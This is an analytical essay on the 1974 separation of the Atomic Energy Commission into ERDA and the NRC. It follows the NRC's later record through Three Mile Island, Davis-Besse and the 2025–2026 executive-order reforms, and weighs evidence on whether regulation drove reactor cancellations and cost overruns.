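Arab oil producers began their embargo in October. On 7 November Nixon launched Project Independence, which was intended to make the country self-sufficient in energy by 1980, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. In a televised address that day he asked Congress to act on the two new agencies first and leave his more controversial proposal for a resources department until later. The House passed the bill by 355 to 25 on 19 December, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House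 > Vote 525*. Its sponsor was Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee, one of the strongest supporters of nuclear power in Congress.

The Senate took longer. Its Government Operations Committee heard from officials, energy companies and environmental groups between December and March. Harold Green, who had studied the Joint Committee with Rosenthal in the early 1960s, also testified. The committee approved a heavily revised bill in May by 10 votes to 0. The House accepted the final version by 372 to 1 on 9 October 1974, according to Voteview, and Ford signed it two days later.

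### Oil shortages or safety

Wellock and Boyle's book is the first detailed account of how the Act passed. Boyle told the Department of Energy (2025) that it highlights several factors behind the AEC's abolition. Two of these, the energy crisis and distrust of the AEC as a regulator, are hard to separate because both worsened at the same time.

Officials put energy before the separation of promotion from regulation when they gave reasons for the bill. That order is weak evidence of what moved them, because they naturally led with the subject that worried voters most in 1974. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file of advice that Ford received before signing, begins with the need to bring scattered research programmes together. It then lists the separation, "a reform long sought by many groups". The Senate report likewise calls separation an "additional purpose".

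Nixon proposed splitting the commission more than three months before the oil embargo, so it cannot have given him the idea. But it did make Congress act faster. The earlier plan for a resources department had stalled in 1971, whereas the House passed the energy bill six weeks after Nixon's televised appeal.

Congress may have separated the promotion of atomic energy from its regulation largely because it was reorganizing energy research, and it might have done so even without pressure from safety critics. The government wanted one agency to study every source of energy, and the AEC already had the best laboratories and most of the scientists. Once the AEC's research arm became the core of an agency that also covered coal and solar power, the staff who licensed nuclear plants had no obvious place there.

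Nixon's 1971 plan makes that account less convincing, because it would also have reorganised energy research but left the AEC's regulators where they were. The Calvert Cliffs ruling, the emergency cooling hearings and the AEC's embarrassment in Kansas all came between that plan and the next one. By 1973, reorganising the AEC without addressing its best-known conflict of interest would have been awkward. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that critics had made it politically necessary to separate the regulators from the rest of the AEC by the time the energy crisis created an urgent need to reorganise.

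The critics had a clearer influence on the design of the new regulator. The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and left its regulatory division intact. The sitting commissioners could have moved to the renamed commission without new Senate confirmation. After environmental groups testified, the senators recalled Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's last chairman, to respond to the groups' concerns, and then rewrote the bill. Their version required the Senate to confirm every commissioner. It also gave the regulator its own research office, because the AEC's 54 safety research managers worked on the development side. Congress kept both changes in the final Act but dropped the committee's plan to make the regulator carry out technical studies for citizens' groups at licensing hearings.

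The senators were also alarmed that bomb material could be stolen. In 1955 Price had trusted companies to guard it out of self-interest, but an internal AEC study now found its protection in private hands "entirely inadequate". The AEC accepted that skilled terrorists might make a credible bomb from 44 pounds of plutonium, and it expected American reactors to produce 600,000 pounds a year by 2000. The committee therefore wanted a separate office for the security of nuclear materials, equal in rank to the office for reactor safety. It took at face value the AEC's forecast that the country would have 1,000 reactors by 2000, when the actual number turned out to be 104.

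### What each side expected and what each agency got

Both the nuclear industry and antinuclear activists supported the new regulator, according to a historical note by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Utilities had complained about delays for years, and Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. The activists hoped a regulator that did not also have to promote nuclear power would be stricter. Both groups could support independence because the Act did not specify how strict or fast the regulator should be.

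Environmental groups were less happy about ERDA, which they expected to favour nuclear power. Their fear was reasonable, because by the Senate committee's figures the AEC would supply about 90 per cent of the new agency's budget, nearly 6,000 permanent employees and some 85,000 contractor employees. The National Science Foundation's solar and geothermal programmes would bring thirteen employees. The senators tried to protect the other technologies by declaring that no energy technology should have "unwarranted priority" and by giving conservation its own assistant administrator.

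| | ERDA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Research on all energy sources, uranium enrichment, nuclear weapons | Licensing and inspection of civilian reactors and materials, with supporting research |
| Leadership | One administrator | Five commissioners |
| Expected budget, fiscal 1975 | $4,193 million | About $140 million |
| Expected staff, without contractors | 7,124 | About 1,900 |

Weapons and other military programmes were the largest item in ERDA's budget, slightly ahead of civilian energy. The breeder was to receive $473 million in the 1975 fiscal year, nearly two-thirds of the money for civilian fission research and more than three times the NRC's entire budget. Supporters of nuclear development in Congress therefore gave up very little by voting for the split. They kept the laboratories and the breeder, and lost a licensing division that had become an embarrassment.

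### The end of the Joint Committee

*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) quotes two observers who wrote that just after the war "the Joint Committee *was* Congress" on atomic questions. The committee's exclusive access to secret data mattered less by the 1970s, because the arguments were now about fish, cancer and cooling water, and any member of Congress could find a scientist willing to discuss them.

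The reorganisation also gave other legislators a say in atomic matters. The Senate's version of the bill came from the Government Operations Committee, which handled the structure of the executive branch. In late 1974 Congress passed another bill, sponsored by Stuart Symington, a Joint Committee member who had criticised the committee. This bill required the Joint Committee's members to report to both houses every year on the development, use and control of nuclear energy, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974).

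Several of the committee's leading figures then left. Holifield and Craig Hosmer retired at the end of 1974, and Symington and John Pastore, a former chairman, at the end of 1976. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over legislation, and the Senate did the same a month later. Congress formally abolished the committee later that year. The Senate gave the regulation of civilian nuclear power to its environment committee and the development of it to its energy committee, much as Congress had divided the AEC's work.

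### Why the repair took so long

Congress had known about the AEC's conflicting duties almost from the start. In the 1950s the Joint Committee's staff considered separate agencies but advised against them, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulators from its other staff but kept them under the same commissioners. By 1974 the regulatory division had 1,400 employees, and recruitment was no longer a good reason to keep it inside the AEC. The industry also no longer needed the AEC to find it customers.

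These changes made separation practical, but they do not explain why Congress finally acted. It may have done so because the 1974 bill for separation also promised nuclear developers a bigger research agency, which gave supporters of nuclear power a strong reason to vote for it. An earlier reform had passed in a similar way. In 1957 Congress made reactor hearings compulsory and the Advisory Committee's safety reports public, over the AEC's objections. Senator Clinton Anderson got these measures through by attaching them to a bill for government accident insurance, which the AEC and the industry badly wanted.

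Two cases are not enough for a general rule, and public anger might have forced a split eventually without an oil crisis. Still, the Act came eighteen years after the first serious study of separation. The Calvert Cliffs judges, by contrast, made the AEC change its environmental reviews within weeks. They could do so because Congress had already passed a general law that applied to every agency, including the AEC, whose own oversight committee had little wish to restrain it.

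## Whether separating the regulator ended the pressure to promote

The NRC began work in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, rule book and licences. Four of its first five commissioners also had AEC experience, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026), a survey of the 42 people who have served as commissioners. A utility with an application under review went on dealing with the same engineers under the same rules, but those engineers no longer worked for an agency that also promoted reactors. If the AEC had failed because it both promoted and regulated reactors, the NRC should soon have behaved differently, but a new statute would not be enough if the cause was the staff's habits or what politicians wanted.

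### A fire and a risk study

On 22 March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam that sealed some cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two affected reactors, according to the NRC. Cables for main and backup systems ran close together, so one fire could damage both. The AEC had accepted this layout when it licensed the plant. The NRC issued guidance on fire protection in 1976 but did not make detailed rules binding on existing plants until 1980.

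The new agency also inherited the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the AEC had begun in 1972. The study's engineers estimated the risk of an accident by multiplying the probabilities of the failures that would lead to it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency pumps fail once in 100 attempts, both should fail together about once in 100,000 years. This calculation is right only if the failures are independent, which they were not at Browns Ferry. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers, wrote a report on nuclear power for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. They add that the study had poor data on equipment and overlooked some causes of accidents, such as ageing parts.

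The NRC published the study in October 1975 with a summary that made reactors look very safe compared with dams, fires and air crashes. In January 1979, after an outside review, the commissioners withdrew their support for the summary. The AEC had long defended its radiation limits, and it seems very unlikely that it would have disowned its best argument for nuclear power. Separating the regulator therefore seems to have helped, at least in this case.

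### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its reactors. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though without a major release of radiation. The AEC's long hearing on emergency cooling had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and regulators had paid much less attention to small leaks and confused operators.

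President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's report that October harshly criticised the NRC. It found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the agency's work, and that the NRC had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. The commission also thought the staff were too preoccupied with licensing new plants to learn from the ones already running. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. People at the NRC and the manufacturer saw the danger, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

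The people who examined the NRC most closely thought that four years of separation had not rid it of the AEC's habits. They also blamed its structure, because five commissioners shared responsibility and nobody was clearly in charge. They proposed a single administrator whom the President could dismiss at will, and a stronger Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more authority over the staff and over emergencies. In December 1979 he replaced the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, with another commissioner, John Ahearne.

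After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for most of a year. According to the NRC, it then put far more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning, plants' operating histories and the small failures that can grow into serious accidents. It also made utilities change equipment and control rooms at plants that were already running or half built. The AEC had rarely demanded so much of so many owners at once. The accident partly explains the change, since any regulator would have had to respond, but the NRC also had no reactor programme of its own to protect when it decided how much to require.

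### Pressure from presidents and Congress

By 1981 the main complaint about the NRC was that it was too slow. That March, President Reagan again made Hendrie chairman, after the previous President had demoted him following an accident. Geiger says people saw the reappointment as a reaction to the slow pace of licensing under Ahearne after the accident. Both Presidents were able to replace the chairman without changing the law.

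Reagan had also promised to abolish the Department of Energy, which had inherited ERDA's work, and in 1982 he asked Congress to move most of its functions to the Commerce Department. Congress declined. Wellock and Boyle end their history of the split in this period, less than ten years after it happened, with both the department and the NRC surviving efforts to dismantle them.

Later critics tried to change how the NRC regulated. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which let a utility get permission to build and run a plant in one step, so that it would not have to fight for permission to start a reactor it had already finished. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, threatened deep cuts unless the agency became less burdensome. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues call what the agency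 went through in the 1990s a "near-death experience".

In 2000 the NRC introduced a new inspection system that gave more weight to the faults most likely to cause an accident. The NRC describes its aim in these years as "to regulate without stifling innovation or over burdening industry", and describes the AEC's aim in much the same way. The law no longer required the regulator to promote nuclear power, but the regulators still worried about asking too much of the industry, because Congress could punish them for it.

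The NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant is better evidence of its attitudes than any mission statement. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants of that type to check the lids of their reactor vessels for cracks by the end of the year. The staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for the inspection, but then let its owner wait until 16 February 2002. On 5 March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, though the NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, the NRC had favored the industry, as critics used to accuse the AEC of doing, even though it had no duty to help the industry.

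### A new mission statement

Congress revisited the regulator's purpose in the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024. It required the NRC to regulate in a way that is "efficient" and "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society, and to rewrite its mission statement to match.

The NRC's old mission statement was about licensing and regulating nuclear materials to protect the public. In the new one, the NRC protects health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies". This is odd, because enabling someone to run a reactor does not protect the people who live near it. The reasoning may have been that a country benefits from reliable power and cleaner air, but those are reasons to build reactors, and promoting reactors used to be another agency's job.

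The statute is milder than the slogan, because a rule that safety requires does not limit nuclear power "unnecessarily". Congress did not tell the NRC to accept more danger, find customers or pay for reactors. But the clause resembles the one from 1954 that required the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation on demonstration plants, and officials who again fear asking too much of the industry can cite it.

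### Executive Order 14300

In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He faulted the NRC for failing at "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", although Congress had taken promotion away from the regulator in 1974. He also said the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and told it to consider the economy and national security when deciding on licences.

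The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. The agency could pause these deadlines only if the applicant was at fault. Companies pay for reviews by the hour, so the order called for caps on those fees to make the agency meet the deadlines. Once construction had begun, the NRC would have much less freedom to demand design changes. The order also told the NRC to cut staff, though not necessarily the people who license new reactors, and to reduce the Advisory Committee to the minimum the law allows.

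Trump gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and eighteen to finish it, making the final deadline 23 November 2026. In March 2026 officials still expected to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May the NRC had 33 rules in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear EOs*, 2026), and its chairman, Ho Nieh, warned that some would be late. In September he told Reuters that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

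Part of the delay comes from the administration's own procedures. The NRC must now send its rules to the White House, which reviews the important ones before and after public comment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, puts the average White House review of an NRC rule at 70 days.

| Subject | Change | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors tested by the Energy or War Department | Companies can use the test results in a commercial application | Final in October |
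| Hearings demanded by opponents | Most to end in about a year, the simplest in about six months | Final in October |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues | Direct final rule announced in November |
| Radiation protection | Operators no longer have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | Proposed in summer |
| Licensing and oversight of reactors | Broad revision for old and new plants | Proposed in September |

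The first of these came six months after the proposal and drew 136 separate comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still show that their plant meets the NRC's requirements and explain how it differs from the test reactor. The hearing rule followed eight days later, Newsroom America reported. The broad revision of licensing and oversight, which has the widest reach of any part of the rewrite, is still a proposal in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

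In March, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed the Advisory Committee's rule as "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The rule has since been renamed. In November, Nieh described it as focusing the committee's expertise "where it matters most", in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the rule, but it takes the committee in roughly the opposite direction from the one the Kemeny Commission recommended.

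### The argument over small doses

The order reopens the policy on radiation exposure, the oldest of the settled policies it affects. American regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. From this linear no-threshold model they derive the rule that a plant already within the legal limits must still keep doses as low as it reasonably can. The rule dates from the AEC's dispute over radiation limits in the early 1970s.

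Trump told the NRC to reconsider both ideas, saying they lack a sound scientific basis and can force plants to guard against less radiation than people receive from nature. The NRC's proposal drops the second idea but keeps the dose limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, an Associated Press story (McDermott 2026), reports that operators would instead have to take stronger precautions as workers' doses approached the limits. Nieh told reporters that the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity" and did not expect big changes at existing large plants.

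The health effects of looser exposure rules are hard to measure. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few hundred millirem, researchers struggle to tell cancers caused by radiation from all the others. The NRC's annual limit for a member of the public, 100 millirem, is well within that range. Pappas warns that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. A plant that releases only a small fraction of what the limit permits could increase its releases several times over without breaking any rule. The extra risk to each neighbour might still be tiny, but the reformers are asking the public to rely on companies to continue good practice that the old rule required.

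### Who runs the agency

On 14 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had been chairman under Biden. No President had dismissed a sitting NRC commissioner before. Hanson said Trump had acted without cause. The Supreme Court has since upheld the President's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Together with a resignation and an expired term, the dismissal left the NRC with three commissioners, the minimum it needs to make decisions lawfully.

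The NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during 2025, including its top career official and its general counsel, according to Geiger. By the end of the year it had five commissioners again, three of whom have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Industry experience is an imperfect measure of industry influence, though. Nieh came from a power company but had earlier spent more than twenty years at the NRC, and a former reactor operator may know better than a congressional aide where a plant is weak.

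The Kemeny Commission had wanted the President to have this power, but its members were worried about regulators being too lenient with the industry. The same power lets a President remove regulators who are too strict. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh replied that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions".

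### The case for reform

The reformers' best point is that a regulator responsible only for safety considers only the harm that reactors cause. If a reactor leaks, Congress will call the commissioners to a hearing. If a utility gives up on a reactor and keeps burning coal, people may die from the smoke and nobody will blame the NRC. Every month of review also costs the applicant money. An agency that never has to weigh these losses can keep adding precautions long after they stop being worthwhile.

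Trump's figures are weaker than this argument. Only two of the reactors that the NRC has allowed companies to start building since 1978 have entered commercial operation, compared with 133 of those approved earlier. But utilities stopped ordering reactors for decades, and the NRC can license only the plants that companies apply to build. The NRC had received the application for the two that opened, at Vogtle in Georgia, by March 2008, and it licensed them in February 2012. They began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. The review was long, at nearly four years, and an 18-month limit would have shortened it by more than two years, but construction took far longer.

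The existing system could also move faster. In March 2026, 21 months early, the NRC finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors that Congress had ordered in 2019. Longstreth and colleagues find that the current reforms bring gains in efficiency, and they want lower fees, simpler environmental reviews and more staff. They also warn that careless changes could damage public confidence and the NRC's independence, both of which the industry has needed for growth. The AEC's defeat over Calvert Cliffs supports this warning.

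### AI and the return of promotion

The critics think promotion is coming back through the regulator's own rules, and Guerra and Khlaaf tie this to AI. They write that AI companies want five to fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Nobody can close that gap by building faster, so companies and officials press for quicker approvals and weaker standards, and justify them by the need to win an AI race. Guerra and Khlaaf also object that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that are meant to supply them, which may give those firms reasons to hurry.

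Demand from AI is a new and urgent reason for putting pressure on the nuclear regulator, but the pressure began decades earlier. Trump named artificial intelligence in the first paragraph of the order as one of the industries that nuclear power could supply, and the NRC is now reconsidering radiation rules that have stood for half a century. However, utilities were already complaining about the AEC's reviews in the 1960s, and Domenici threatened the NRC's budget long before anyone built data centres for chatbots.

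Their argument about timing raises a further worry, which they could have developed more. If few new reactors can be ready by 2028, weaker rules will do little to solve the AI companies' immediate problem. Yet those rules will apply to plants that run for forty years or more, whatever happens to demand for AI.

Their objection to using language models to write licence applications is more original. Microsoft and others offer tools that do this to save engineers time. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that engineers come to understand a plant's safety partly by working out the argument for it, so a company that generates the documents may submit a convincing case that nobody on its staff fully understands. That seems a fair warning about generating the first draft of the central safety argument, but it is less persuasive for the thousands of pages of site data and cross-references that go with it.

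### What the split can secure

Separation gave the NRC a staff and budget that no reactor programme could take from it, a protection the AEC's safety researchers never had. It also placed some limits on later politicians. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, though it may do so when it requires more. An executive order cannot change that ruling. Trump could shrink the Advisory Committee but not abolish it, because Congress had written it into the Atomic Energy Act. Most of the new rules still have to go through public comment, and a court can strike down a rule that the NRC fails to justify.

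Presidents choose the regulator's commissioners and chairman, and can now dismiss them. Congress sets its budget and can redefine its mission, as it did by a huge majority in 2024. Separation therefore protected the regulator from the AEC's conflict between developing reactors and reviewing their safety, but did much less to protect it from a President or Congress that wanted more reactors. In 1974 the internal conflict and the political pressure seemed like one problem because the AEC faced both.

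The order's 18-month limit may show how much independence the NRC has left. Nieh told Reuters that "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe", and that the staff will take more time if they need it. A good test would be a diligent applicant whose design raises a hard safety question in the seventeenth month. If the NRC goes past the deadline to resolve the question and the commissioners keep their jobs, critics will have less reason to worry about its independence.

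## Whether regulation stopped reactor construction

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and they ordered no more for about thirty years after that. Scholl and Erwin largely blame the government. If regulation did end American reactor construction, that is the strongest argument against giving an AI agency similar powers.

People who say regulation stopped reactor construction may mean that the 1946 monopoly delayed civilian nuclear power, that the AEC's and NRC's rules made reactors too expensive, or that the NRC refused to license them. The evidence that the monopoly caused a harmful delay is weak, and the NRC denied almost no license applications. The rules did raise costs, but researchers disagree about how much, and some of the best-known figures cover less than they seem to.

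### The first power stations

The Soviet Union connected a 5-megawatt reactor at Obninsk to its grid in June 1954. Britain opened Calder Hall, which made plutonium for bombs as well as electricity, in October 1956. The United States followed with Shippingport in December 1957, three and a half years after Obninsk and a little over a year after Calder Hall. Shippingport produced 60 megawatts, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*.

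The monopoly is a poor explanation for this, because the Soviet and British governments also owned their reactors. Priorities differed between countries. Britain was short of coal and wanted plutonium, while the United States had plenty of cheap fuel and assigned its reactor engineers to submarines first. Private American companies might have been faster than all three governments, but the pessimistic industry studies of 1953 make that seem unlikely, and no country tried leaving the job to private companies.

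A delay in the 1950s also cannot explain why orders dried up in the 1970s, since utilities bought reactors by the dozen in between.

### Refusals and cancellations

By the end of 1982 utilities had abandoned 100 reactors, or 45 per cent of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. These figures come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency. The study also collected the utilities' reasons for abandoning the reactors, and a utility could give more than one.

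| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About half |
| Trouble raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, none for this reason alone |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| Refusal by a state authority | 6 |

States made all six refusals, for reasons that included low demand and cheaper alternatives. In January 1984, an NRC licensing board turned down the finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the work, but the NRC granted the licence before the end of the year.

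Although utilities had good reason to blame federal regulators rather than their own forecasts, none attributed a cancellation to regulation alone. The Energy Information Administration checked their reasons against industry-wide data and agreed that regulation alone was not enough to justify a cancellation. But it noted that new rules could lengthen a project and raise its cost until coal looked cheaper or the utility ran out of money. Regulation was therefore partly responsible for some of the cancellations in the other rows of the table.

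Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s to about 3 per cent after the oil shocks, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a post by the energy researchers Koomey and Hultman. At 7 per cent, demand doubles in ten years, while at 3 per cent it grows by about a third. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 per cent more. Interest rates also reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which made borrowing for a ten-year project very expensive. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covered power plants of every kind and listed weak demand and financing difficulties ahead of slow, uncoordinated regulation.

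Weak demand should have hurt coal plants too, but from 1972 to 1982 utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. The Energy Information Administration thought reactors were more vulnerable because they took longer to build and their final costs were higher and less predictable. Regulation contributed to all three problems, so the comparison with coal is better evidence for the critics of regulation than the utilities' own explanations are.

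Hultman and Koomey (2013) note that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. This is good evidence that the accident and the NRC's response to it were not the only causes. It does not rule out regulation in general as a cause, because the AEC and the NRC had been adding requirements for years before 1979.

### Two jumps in cost

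*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the most widely cited study of reactor costs. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide, and compares their "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

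Nordhaus returned to these results in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The essay also describes an earlier jump in costs. Reactors completed under the rules that followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling cost about 25 per cent more than earlier ones and took over two years longer. Costs jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules, which is probably the best evidence against the regulators.

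It is still hard to know how much of the 2.8 to blame on the new rules. If researchers sort reactors by completion date, projects that ran late for any reason tend to fall into the later, more expensive group. Many of these projects also continued through the slump, when utilities short of cash or customers had reason to slow the work. Slower work means paying for guards, supervisors and rented cranes for longer, and overnight cost includes those expenses. The new rules evidently did not force every builder to overspend. St Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident, took only six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the 2016 paper.

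Costs were also climbing fast before the accident. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the increase at 190 per cent across the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 and finished before the accident. If Nordhaus's 25 per cent figure is right, the Calvert Cliffs ruling explains only a small part of that increase. The government's guides to acceptable reactor design and construction also multiplied, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count cited by the policy scholar Roger Pielke in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026). Regulators often applied new guides to half-built plants, and workers sometimes had to tear out finished work.

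*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016), published in the same journal, criticised the study mainly for leaving out interest, which is a large part of the real cost of a plant that takes ten years to build. The reply also said that the study's French figures came from an audit that understated total costs by more than 30 per cent, and that its South Korean figures came from the national utility without independent checking. The South Korean figures mattered a great deal because South Korea was the only country in the study where costs seemed to fall in the modern era. The original researchers responded in *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017), accusing their critics of confusing different measures, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimates and final costs.

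The critics are right that studies of overnight costs leave out interest, but including it would make slow regulation look worse. If a new rule delays a plant by three years, the owner pays three more years of interest.

### Countries that kept building

Pielke uses the same data, in 2010 dollars, to compare the United States with countries that went on ordering reactors.

| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Time to build |
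|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, rising to nearly $11,000 after the accident | 40 to 60 months in the 1960s, often 150 to 200 by the late 1970s |
| France | Modest rises within each series of reactors, larger ones between designs | 65 to 90 months for the main early series |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400 in the 1970s, then $2,200 to $5,700 | About 48 months on average |
| South Korea | About $3,500 for the first reactor, $1,690 for two begun in 1997, up to $2,061 since | 50 to 58 months, then 72 to 79 |

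Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, find that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, but halved in China by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. They credit China's stable regulation and its domestic suppliers, some of whose parts cost half as much as imports.

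France had no Calvert Cliffs ruling, and a single state utility built its plants. If costs doubled even there, some of the American increase probably came from the move to bigger, more complicated reactors. Nordhaus would answer that safety standards made the reactors complicated. France's latest design has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as earlier commercial reactors.

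South Korea is the best evidence that reactors can get cheaper, if we can trust its utility's figures. A single company designs, builds and owns the plants there, and it repeated one standard design for years, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing manufacturers. South Korea's rules were also more stable, but we cannot tell how much this helped because so much else was different. Lax checking also led to a scandal over parts certificates in 2012, which delayed several of the country's reactors.

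### Supervisors, steel and concrete

American reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience, whereas manufacturers' costs usually fall with practice. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses data on 107 reactors to show that the cost per kilowatt rose by 115 per cent each time the country doubled its total nuclear capacity. For three of the four standard designs studied separately, the first plant built was the cheapest.

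They then compared the cost of one Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987, using 61 categories from a government database. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Pielke attributes much of this to regulation, because engineers and supervisors had to satisfy the NRC's changing demands. A good deal of it could also be called bad management. The people who compiled the database blamed the spread of safety rules, but also designers who had too little time before construction began, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. We cannot tell from their explanation how much of the 72 per cent came from regulation and how much from management.

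In this paper, Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated how much safety rules raised the cost of the containment building. They calculated the building's cost from the volume of steel and concrete, the price of each, and the wages needed to install them. The cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on the site. Safety also influenced the building's design, but they could not separate that from Westinghouse's other aims, so the 30 per cent is not an upper limit. It is also not an estimate for a whole power station, because the costs they modelled were only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

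Falling labour productivity was a large part of the problem. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by about 40 per cent and the amount of concrete by about half, a far worse decline than in the rest of the construction industry. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, which suggests that the NRC's response to the accident contributed. Yet interviews with workers found that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way. Regulators can cause some of this lost time by repeatedly changing the plans, but contractors can also cause it by ordering materials late.

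*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each party contributed to overruns by comparing two model plants of the same size, both entering service in 1987. One represents the better American projects of the time and takes 72 months to build. The other represents the median, takes 98 months and costs $1.31 billion more, including interest. The study attributes 40.6 per cent of the extra cost to design and management, 26.1 per cent to construction subcontractors, 22.2 per cent to the regulator and 11.2 per cent to equipment suppliers.

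The regulator's share of the extra cost is reported to a decimal place but is much less certain than that. In the model, mistakes and changes multiply the cost of the work by 1.327. The researchers choose a factor of 1.127 for the designers' lack of skill and 1.063 for the builders'. They attribute the remaining factor of 1.107 to designs that were incomplete when construction began, and assume the regulator was to blame for those. If they rate the builders' skill somewhat lower, the builders' share of the extra cost rises to 38.2 per cent. Nearly all of the increase comes out of the regulator's share, which drops to about 10 per cent.

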